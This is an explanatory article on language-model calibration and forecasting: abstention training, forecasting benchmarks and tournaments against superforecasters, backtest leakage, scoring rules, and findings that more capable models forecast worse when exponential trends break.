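Researchers trained one model at five levels of c and described the level in words at the end of each problem, from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful". On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, moving from the boldest to the most cautious level cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

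These figures imply that the cautious model declined at least 73% of the problems. Even then, at most two-thirds of its answers were right, although c was 0.8. The formula permits some of this guessing. For a problem that the model gets right in 40% of attempts, the formula's value at c = 0.8 is highest when the model tries a third of the time, whereas under the strict rule it would never try. Avoiding a model that declines every problem requires some extra guessing.

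The caution carried over to other subjects, although the training used only mathematics. On AbstentionBench, the model's score on a measure that penalises both missed and needless abstentions rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. A standard model of the same size scored 0.59. In the game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, rewarding a safe finish also raised the share of puzzles solved from 67% to 77%. Without that reward, a safe move that left the puzzle unsolved earned nothing, and the model made more fatal moves late in the game.

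### A missing fact and an uncertain future

Abstaining is a good response to questions such as a stranger's birthday, where the answer exists but the model doesn't know it, and the user can look it up. A probability would add nothing, and Kalai and colleagues note that it would sound odd for a model to say it was 1/365 certain of 7 March.

"I don't know" can be the wrong response to a question about the future, because the user can't look up the answer and may have to act before it is known. Suppose a shipping company asks whether a strait will close next year, and the model answers only when it is at least 75% sure. If its evidence points to a 10% chance of closure, it should answer "no", since it is 90% sure. If the chance were 40%, it would be only 60% sure of "no" and should reply "I don't know". But if preparing costs $1 million and an unprepared closure costs $20 million, the company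 should prepare whenever the chance exceeds 5%, so it needs the model's probability estimate, which neither reply gives.

AbstentionBench can't show which models make this mistake, because it counts expressing uncertainty or adding caveats as abstention. "Nobody can know" and "about 10%, for these reasons" could get the same score. The models' good results on questions with unknown answers therefore don't show whether they would give a useful estimate.

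Training can reward estimates directly. Arora and colleagues compared their own method with one in which the model states an answer and a confidence, and a worse Brier score for that confidence lowers its reward. Models trained this way were worse at deciding when to answer mathematics problems, but the stated confidence is the useful part of a forecast.

The number also needs a basis that the user can check. The model might write that the strait has closed in four of the last 80 years, which suggests 5%, and that it doubled this figure because of a current dispute. The company can then question the count or the doubling. If the strait has never closed, the model should label its figure as a judgement drawn from looser comparisons. Such judgements may be badly overconfident about extreme outcomes. When even those comparisons are missing, as with the name of France's leader in 2090, the model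 should decline to name anyone.

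## Forecasting tournaments and live tests on future events

The organisers of forecasting tournaments and live tests collect models' probabilities on many open questions, such as whether a strait will close next year, then wait for the outcomes and score the forecasts. A model can't have memorised an outcome that doesn't exist yet. Metaculus (2026), a company that runs a forecasting website, gives this as the reason its benchmark resists contamination.

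A model in a live test cannot have memorised the answer, but it may be repeating forecasts that other people made. Forecasting sites publish their users' estimates, and prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, can be read as probabilities.

### How a forecasting system works

The leading entrants put a language model inside a larger system that can search for recent information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which led the institute's test in July 2026. The system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and keeps the recent, relevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

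Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) includes the prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots. Metaculus asks the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about, and to give the status quo extra weight because the world mostly changes slowly. That last instruction is sound for ordinary questions, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the tournament the paper covers resolved as No, but it also pushes the model towards predicting that an unprecedented event won't happen.

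Combining several forecasts reduces error for a simple mathematical reason. If K runs of a system give probabilities with an average of f̄, then

$$(\bar f-o)^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-o)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

where o is again 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one run says 20%, another says 60%, and the event doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, but the combined forecast of 40% scores 0.16. The gain comes entirely from disagreement between the runs. If they have all accepted the same false report, like the invented stories in Zhang and Stadie's experiment, averaging won't help.

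Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, while the others used 1.00. It estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of model progress, if the model is already strong.

### How answers leak into tests on past questions

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers run backtests, in which a system is supposed to forecast past events using only information from before they happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways that information about the outcomes can leak into these tests.

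The way questions are selected for a backtest can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 can include this question only because she had died, since it would otherwise stay open until 2026. A system given the date of the test can therefore infer that the answer is No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

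Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are restricted to earlier pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although the date became politically important only with the Capitol riot of 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another was old, but the search engine had probably ranked it highly because of what happened later.

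Some researchers write forecasting questions from news reports published after the events. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset containing this example are too specific in this way, though they call this judgement subjective. They have no proof that leakage raised any particular system's score.

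This kind of leakage is worst for surprising events, because the question itself reveals the event. Many questions written in 2021 about 2020 would mention lockdowns and vaccines, which would tell a forecaster most of what there was to foresee. Live tests avoid this problem, but they cover only what somebody thought to ask about, so an event that nobody imagined doesn't affect anyone's score.

### ForecastBench

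ForecastBench issues 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, generated from published data series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents, and half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record of accurate probability forecasts.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that several systems had likely matched the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about novel, one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data.

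A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

The humans and the current systems on ForecastBench never answered the same questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, reports that 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. To compare them with later entrants, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from each forecaster's on every market question. On the 57 market questions from that round that have resolved, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters'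 adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi has an adjusted score of −0.0220 on later questions.

The comparison is fair only if the market was equally hard to beat in both periods, and it may have become harder. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports heavy use of AI on Polymarket, one of the sites that supply ForecastBench's questions. If AI traders have made prices more accurate, the benchmark now understates how good the AI systems are.

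Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the comparison is too favourable to the models. The company has an interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its points deserve an answer. The humans in 2024 hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although earlier randomised trials found that teams do better than individuals. The company also doubts that the market questions are as novel as the institute suggests. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, which forecasters can largely answer from sports statistics and climate records.

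The institute had already listed the age of the human forecasts as a caveat and announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment replies that another single round would go out of date in the same way. It eventually would, but having humans and machines answer the same questions on the same day would remove the main weakness of the present comparison.

### Copying the market

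ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In an earlier post, the institute reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which suggests that the model mostly repeated them. Good Judgment complains that nobody has checked whether the top systems do the same.

Dominus tried to measure how well a forecaster could score by copying the displayed price. On ForecastBench's published scale, always saying 50% earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. In August 2026, submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still worse than copying it.

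Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with 76.6 and 75.6 points. Both beat the market if tested alone, which Dominus considers fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Dominus describes the market baseline as the price that forecasters saw, but the scoring rule uses the slightly more accurate price on the due date.

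Copying the market price therefore explains much of the field's overall performance, but copying alone can't explain Cassi's lead over the market. Cassi's system might still start from the price and correct it, as the superforecasters did. They saw the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

According to Dominus, the institute answered that systems with search tools can find current prices anyway, so the right test is whether they improve on those prices. That is a reasonable way to score a forecaster, but it doesn't show how well the systems would do on an unprecedented event that nobody is betting on. The institute had disclosed that the best models in its original study all had access to the crowd's forecast. Dominus found no comparable test of the outside entries without the price.

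Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* backtest on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.0064 worse on the Brier score, so one such meeting is very weak evidence that superforecasters are better than the market.

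### Tournaments with current human forecasts

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so the bots are not compared with an outdated human baseline. Metaculus chooses ten professional forecasters by their records on its site and the ten best bots by their results on separate questions. In Spring 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

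On a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score against the professionals is

$$100\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right)$$

and on one that resolves No, the probabilities of No take their place. A negative average means that the bots gave lower probabilities to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for six seasons, and the third column below converts them into average differences in probability.

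| Season | Bots' score | Probability bots gave the actual outcome | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always differ by at least that much. But it also implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be as large as about six points in either direction. The small improvement since spring is within that noise, while the improvement since 2025 is much larger than it. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026 that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, but the spring results, published in September, showed a gap of only 1.25 points.

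Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to a team doesn't necessarily help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. This is a separate contest open to people and machines. The Hindustan Times reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, said he had built the winning bot in under 150 hours. The questions covered a four-month season and included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak from a ship. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters available, and the scoring rewarded forecasts that were close to the truth for longest, which probably helps a bot that can update every question at any hour.

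First place in a single contest also depends on luck. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions can depend on one event, such as a presidential election. Suppose every question in a contest will resolve one way if the Republicans win and the other way if the Democrats do, and each party has an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50% on every question and scores 0.25. Someone who bets everything on one party is equally likely to score a perfect 0 or a 1. That is worse on average, but with enough entrants, somebody is likely to have made the right bet. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

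FutureEval is the better evidence of the two, and it suggests that the best systems and the best people are about equally good at questions of this kind. This doesn't show that either forecasts well in absolute terms. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sport and film revenues. People may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case AI will stop improving at about the human level. The essay puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond that level.

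### Why an average score hides surprises

Suppose a tournament has 50 questions about unlikely events, and one of them happens. A forecaster who says 2% every time has a Brier score of

$$\frac{49\times 0.02^2+0.98^2}{50}=0.0196$$

Suppose one of 50 events happens. A forecaster who gives every event a 2% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0196, while one who calls every event impossible by saying 0% gets 0.0200, a difference of 0.0004. On ForecastBench's market questions, the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters is 0.0047, about 12 times as large, and it can't yet be distinguished from chance. If the true chance is always 2%, it would take nearly 800 independent questions for the gap between the 2% and 0% forecasters to reach two standard errors.

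The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalizes overconfidence far more heavily. A forecaster who says 0% loses infinitely many points if the event happens, which is one reason for bots to keep their probabilities above a minimum. If one event in 50 happens, a forecaster who always gives a minimum of 0.1% loses to one who always says 2% by about 4 points per question. If none happens, the first forecaster wins by about 1.9 points per question. Both gaps are far larger than the 0.26 points between people and bots in the summer, so the ranking of these two forecasters would depend on whether a surprise happened during the season.

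An average score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the even-odds questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One who has no skill on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, but the first would be more useful for early warning of disasters.

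About half the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, according to Dominus. If the same share applies to the superforecasters' 57 resolved questions, about 28 of them had prices that extreme. If the unlikely outcomes on those 28 questions had an average chance of 2%, we would expect fewer than one to happen. A sample this small can't show whether people or models handle surprises well.

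### Differences between subjects

A question's subject is a poor guide to how novel it is. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of ForecastBench's questions in which 3,353 of 6,402 concern security and defence. Of those, 3,220 come from a database of armed conflict and follow a few templates, such as whether violence in a given country will rise above its recent level. These questions share a subject with the crises that worry governments, but a long series of past figures helps in answering them.

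Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 or earlier 25 yes-or-no questions in each of six subjects, without search. The models got 84% to 88% right on geopolitics, but only 40% to 56% on finance and 48% to 60% on sport. Each question is worth four percentage points, so only large differences are meaningful. Scores on geopolitics may be high because most of the dramatic events in the questions didn't happen, in which case always answering No would also have done well.

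Some of the paper's Brier scores look wrong. GPT-4.1 got 22 of the 25 geopolitical questions right but has a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities agreed with its answers, its score could be at most 0.34, the average of 0.25 for each of the 22 correct answers and 1 for each of the three wrong ones. When the model answered No, it probably gave its confidence in No, and the researchers scored that number as the probability of Yes.

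Karkar and Chopra then added up to ten news extracts to each question. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance questions rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment questions fell from 68% to 40%. In one case, a model was 85% confident that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. After reading headlines about a likely rise above that level, it wrongly predicted, with 65% confidence, that they would. The headlines were about a possible rise, which the government had not imposed by the deadline.

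### Questions that take years to resolve

Nearly all of this evidence covers a few months at most. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. People forecast less accurately the further ahead they look. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Nobody has a comparable result for AI systems over several years, because good ones haven't existed that long.

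Language models will still forecast unprecedented events if asked. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system built by the company FutureSearch estimated a 7% chance, after five minutes of research, that an American project would help to halve the rate of colds and similar infections by 2040. It gave specific reasons that a reader could check, including the 200 or more viruses involved and 50 years of failed vaccine work.

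The system also wrote that success would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If there were a 20% chance of such acceleration, and it gave the project a 40% chance of success, the probability of success by that route alone would be 8%, which is higher than the system's whole estimate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a second forecast, about AI, and the track record for forecasts of that kind is worse.

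Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly may fail in a field that changes this fast. But the outcomes of questions about AI progress share a common cause, so many of the misses may come from a single mistake.

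Most questions about the arrival of advanced AI remain open, and those that resolve first are a biased sample. A question about whether some kind of AI will exist by 2040 can resolve as Yes at any time, but as No only at the deadline. Until then, every such question that resolves will resolve as Yes, which makes forecasters look too cautious. The answer to the question about the Queen was predictable for the same reason. Questions with a deadline at the end of each year don't have this problem, so the repeated misses on those are better evidence that forecasters are too cautious.

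Planners often want to know what would follow if advanced AI arrived early. The institute tested AI systems on such conditional forecasts about a year before the essay appeared, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's staff also said that telling a system to assume fast progress mostly raises its estimates on AI questions, without the system working out what else would change.

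The institute is now testing conditional forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, then compare how often each outcome occurs with the probability the system gave it. Tournaments on real events can't do this, because each event happens only once. But like the ARC-AGI-3 games, Freeciv has fixed rules, so the results may not carry over to real events.

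## Forecasts when a trend breaks

Most tournament questions ask for a single probability, such as the chance that a price will pass a certain level. A hospital preparing for an epidemic also needs to know how many patients to expect and how much worse it could get. These numbers are hardest to forecast before a regime change, when a series stops following its earlier pattern. An epidemic that has doubled every week for two months will stop doubling at some point, but the case counts so far don't show when.

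*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports that more capable language models make worse forecasts of fast-growing series whose trend may break. Researchers call this inverse scaling, because more capable models usually do better. The Forecasting Research Institute, where all three authors work, judged in July that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters on its own benchmark. Both findings can be true, partly because they rest on different scoring methods.

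### Scoring a range of outcomes

Merrill and colleagues asked each model for five numbers per forecast, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The 90th percentile is a number that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. Pinball loss scores one such number. If q is the stated percentile, τ is its level (0.9 for the 90th) and y is what happens, the loss is

$$L=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

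Lower is better. At the 90th percentile, each case above the stated number costs 0.9 and each case below it costs 0.1.

Suppose model A's 90th percentile forecast for an outbreak is 10,000 cases and model B's is 2,000. If 1,000 people fall ill, A's quantile loss is 0.1 × 9,000 = 900 and B's is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If 12,000 fall ill, A's loss is 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 and B's is 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000. A's loss is therefore 800 higher than B's in the mild outbreak and 7,200 lower in the severe one. If these are the only two possibilities, A's expected loss is lower only when the severe outbreak has more than a 10% chance.

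The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, covers the whole forecast:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int \big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[y\le z]\big)^2\,dz$$

F(z) is the stated probability of at most z cases, and the other term is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 if it wasn't. The squared difference is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question "Will there be at most z cases?", and the integral adds these scores over every possible z.

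A single yes-or-no question can therefore give a different ranking. Suppose 1,000 people fell ill, and the question was whether there would be more than 500 cases. If A said 95% and B said 80%, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.04, so A looks much better. If the question was whether there would be more than 5,000 cases, A might have said 30% and B 2%, which gives 0.09 and 0.0004. CRPS combines the Brier scores for every such threshold, so a model with a very high upper range adds to its error across thousands of possible case numbers.

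### Civilisations that collapse

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) turns Freeciv, a civilisation-building game, into a forecasting test. Computer players start a game, and the researchers freeze it at turn 60. The model receives a report of about 300 lines listing each civilisation's treasury, cities, technologies and recent events. It then forecasts quantities such as the number of cities at seven later turns, from 90 to 270. Because the researchers generate the games, no model can have read about the outcome. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely could read current values from the report almost perfectly, so their errors came from the forecasting.

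Merrill and colleagues compared the accuracy of 28 models with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests. They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if the more capable model is always more accurate and −1 if it is always less accurate. The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon, 30 turns ahead, and −0.42 at the longest, 210 turns ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation at 210 turns is −0.72 to −0.02, so the games alone are fairly weak evidence of a reversal.

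The reversal appeared in quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games, and territory, population and the number of cities often shrank too. All four had negative correlations at the longest horizon. The correlations were positive for the overall score and for technologies, which a civilisation cannot lose in these games. Merrill and colleagues put the chance of this exact split at 1 in 64 if the signs were random, but acknowledge in an appendix that the true chance is higher because the questions share the same games.

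The 90th percentile accounts for most of the change. More capable models set it higher, in line with the growth they had seen, which made their forecasts worse when a civilisation declined. Their 10th percentiles were no better or worse than those of weaker models. But Lee and colleagues report that treasuries ended below the stated 10th percentile about half the time at the two longest horizons, rather than the expected 10%. That may be the more serious error for anyone guarding against a collapse.

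More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, with a correlation of +0.45. Merrill and colleagues also converted the models' ranges for the four collapsible quantities into answers to yes-or-no questions. More capable models did better on these answers by Brier score (+0.50) but worse on the original ranges by CRPS (−0.51), although the underlying forecasts were identical.

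To test conditional forecasts, Lee and colleagues changed a civilisation's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and replayed the game from there. All nine models forecast the altered game somewhat better when told about the change, but some forecasts were still poor. In one republic test, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

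People may find the games just as hard. In a pilot study, ten participants answered 24 questions about two games. Their combined forecast scored 0.154, compared with 0.152 for giving each available answer equal probability.

### Simulated epidemics

A game has too many moving parts to show whether the growth or the collapse causes the problem. Merrill and colleagues therefore simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of N people into S susceptible, I infected and R recovered. Each day,

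$$\text{new infections}=\beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}$$

where β is the transmission rate. Infections grow exponentially while almost everyone is still susceptible. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30% to 70%. The language models saw the first 60 days as a list of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line and then dropped sharply. The correlation for these was +0.61, and it stayed positive when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore doesn't reverse the usual advantage of more capable models. An appendix describes this +0.61 correlation as null, which contradicts the main text and its confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.82.

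According to the paper, more capable models can make larger errors when exponential growth slows because they recognise the growth more readily and extend it further. An outbreak that grew by 20% a day for 210 days would become about 40 million billion times larger. If the outbreak slows early, a model that projected this growth will be wrong by far more than a weaker model that predicted a modest rise.

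Every simulated epidemic in this experiment slows down within the forecast period, so a very high 90th percentile could hardly ever prove justified at the longer horizons. Judging such forecasts fairly would also require cases where exponential growth continued. Some of the forecasts were indefensible anyway, because they implied more infections than there are people on Earth.

The clearest examples come from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Merrill and colleagues tested the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, before and after post-training, on 100 new epidemics and 100 straight-line series without a crash. The table gives the average CRPS at 210 days, excluding the most extreme series.

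| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, average | Straight lines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, before post-training | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B, after | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, before post-training | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B, after | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Post-training made the error at least ten times larger on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The experiment can't show which part of post-training was responsible, because Meta combined several kinds and released only the final version. The models also had to continue a bare list of numbers, an unusual task for a model trained to hold conversations.

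### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The researchers then gave the models historical data, again as unlabelled numbers: daily COVID-19 cases, American house prices up to December 2005, consumer prices during hyperinflations, and weekly measles counts from American states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. In a further test, they told the models what the numbers described.

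| Series | Correlation, numbers only | Change after naming the subject |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 60 countries | −0.54 | +0.88 |
| House prices, 19 metropolitan areas | −0.67 | +0.86 |
| Measles, 1,339 state seasons | −0.41 | +0.36 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 | +0.24 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 | 0.00 |

(The two columns use slightly different sets of models. The measles figure in the first is for 20 weeks ahead. At two weeks, the correlation was +0.64.)

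Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on recent American data and +0.22 on epidemics from 1919 to 1951, neither distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had identified steep growth with a possible break as the trigger before they tested either disease, and influenza rises less steeply than severe measles outbreaks. The result fits their account but doesn't strongly confirm it, because the samples were small. With 27 models and a correlation of +0.14, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to +0.5, and the historical test included only seven models.

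Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken, so these series can't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Measles is the best of the real-world tests because they didn't select the seasons by severity. But each measles series starts as cases begin to rise, and the forecast period extends past the peak, so almost every one contains a break.

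The measles results also complicate the claim that capable models predict too much growth. Sixteen weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded the average model's 90th percentile in 79% of the series, so most forecasts were far too low. More capable models tended to place that percentile more accurately. They also had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts.

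Their worse CRPS must therefore come mainly from assigning probability to case numbers higher than in nearly any real outbreak. OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of xAI's Grok 4.1 had average errors above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for three older models from the French company Mistral. Merrill and colleagues attribute the losses to routine seasons in which cases stayed low, but a smaller number of very large overestimates would fit their coverage figures better.

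Which model is preferable depends on how the forecast is used. An epidemiologist would discard a prediction of a billion measles cases in Ohio, and might do better with the more capable model on the remaining seasons. Software that orders hospital supplies automatically might place an order based on that prediction.

### What the models know about the series

Naming the subject helped most for COVID-19 and house prices, but the COVID-19 prompts also gave the country and starting date, and the house-price prompts gave the city. The models' training text covers the pandemic and the housing crash, so their answers may have been memorized outcomes instead of forecasts. Paleka and colleagues' warnings about backtests apply here too.

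A better test of general knowledge added one sentence telling the models only that the measles numbers described a communicable disease, with no name, place or year. Among the 23 models in this comparison, the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks, but only from −0.49 to −0.39 at 12 weeks. Knowing that epidemics end evidently helped. A vaguer reminder that the trend might or might not continue didn't help with COVID-19 and made little difference for hyperinflation.

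The hyperinflation result is harder to explain, because the models had learned the history. The researchers asked four models what had happened to each of the 12 economies, and 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis. The two misses were about Indonesia between 1993 and 1997, mostly before its currency collapsed, so even those answers were reasonable.

Claude Opus 4.6 considered that the trend might break when it forecast Brazilian prices from data for 1985 to 1989. It wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", which would add uncertainty on the lower side, but then continued, "But following the trend...". Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

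Doubting a reform was reasonable. Brazil had introduced new currencies in 1986 and 1989 without ending its inflation, and it didn't achieve lasting stability until 1994. But the forecast didn't need to predict the date of a successful reform. It needed only to allow for slower price growth over part of the period. If the forecast was for 48 months ahead, the longest horizon in this test, overestimating each month's price growth by a factor of 1.39 would produce an error of seven million. (Whether the written reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its numbers is a question of faithfulness.)

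### More reasoning, better tools and newer models

Most models in the epidemic, housing and inflation tests ran on their lowest reasoning setting. To see whether this mattered, Merrill and colleagues reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with much longer reasoning. GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks, but the forecasts for 16 and 20 weeks hardly changed. In the games, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that reasoned at their normal settings. Eleven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign here that more reasoning removes the problem.

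Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, that current evidence doesn't establish that language models extend number series more accurately than specialised programs. In one experiment they cite, removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model is more useful for finding information that the series doesn't yet contain. During an epidemic, for example, it can find news that a government plans to close schools and pass it to a specialised epidemic model, which accounts for the falling number of people left to infect.

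Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, is the most capable model in the study, and companies have since released considerably stronger ones. Merrill and colleagues argue that scale alone is unlikely to correct the problem if training keeps rewarding accuracy on yes-or-no questions. They may be right, but predicting that newer models will do even worse extends a trend across models, and such trends can break too, as one did with the disguised planning tasks.

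### Uncertainty about capabilities nobody has seen

Forecasts about future AI systems have even less data behind them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked how much damage ransomware gangs using AI systems of different abilities would do to small and medium-sized firms. They defined ability by the hardest hacking task a system could solve. The highest level was a system that could solve every task in two benchmarks, which no AI could do at the time.

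Nine cybersecurity experts estimated values such as the number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack. For each, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same kinds of estimates while playing five different experts. Its success probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

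Murray and colleagues compared estimates of total damage at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best available system and a more capable hypothetical one. The human experts' combined estimates became more heavy-tailed as capability increased, with more weight on outcomes far from the middle, and their uncertainty was greatest for the hypothetical system. The simulated experts' uncertainty was similar at all three levels and smallest for the best available system. To adjust for the humans' larger estimates, the comparison measures each distribution relative to its own middle half.

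Part of the difference may come from asking one model to play every expert. The spread in the human estimates includes real disagreement among nine people, and five experts played by Claude probably disagree less. No one knows the true damage, so the humans' wider ranges could be wrong. But it is sensible to be less certain about a system that doesn't exist yet, and the simulated experts' ranges didn't reflect this.

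A range that is too narrow can also distort the average. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculated the mean from the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

Suppose an attack most likely costs $10 million but could cost anything from nothing to $140 million. The mean is $30 million. Lowering only the maximum to $20 million cuts it to $10 million. In some other scenarios, the simulated experts gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the starting estimates they had seen. This helped to produce the odd result that current AI would reduce the expected damage from espionage by the most capable state hackers. (The simulated experts also argued that AI tools would get in such hackers' way.)

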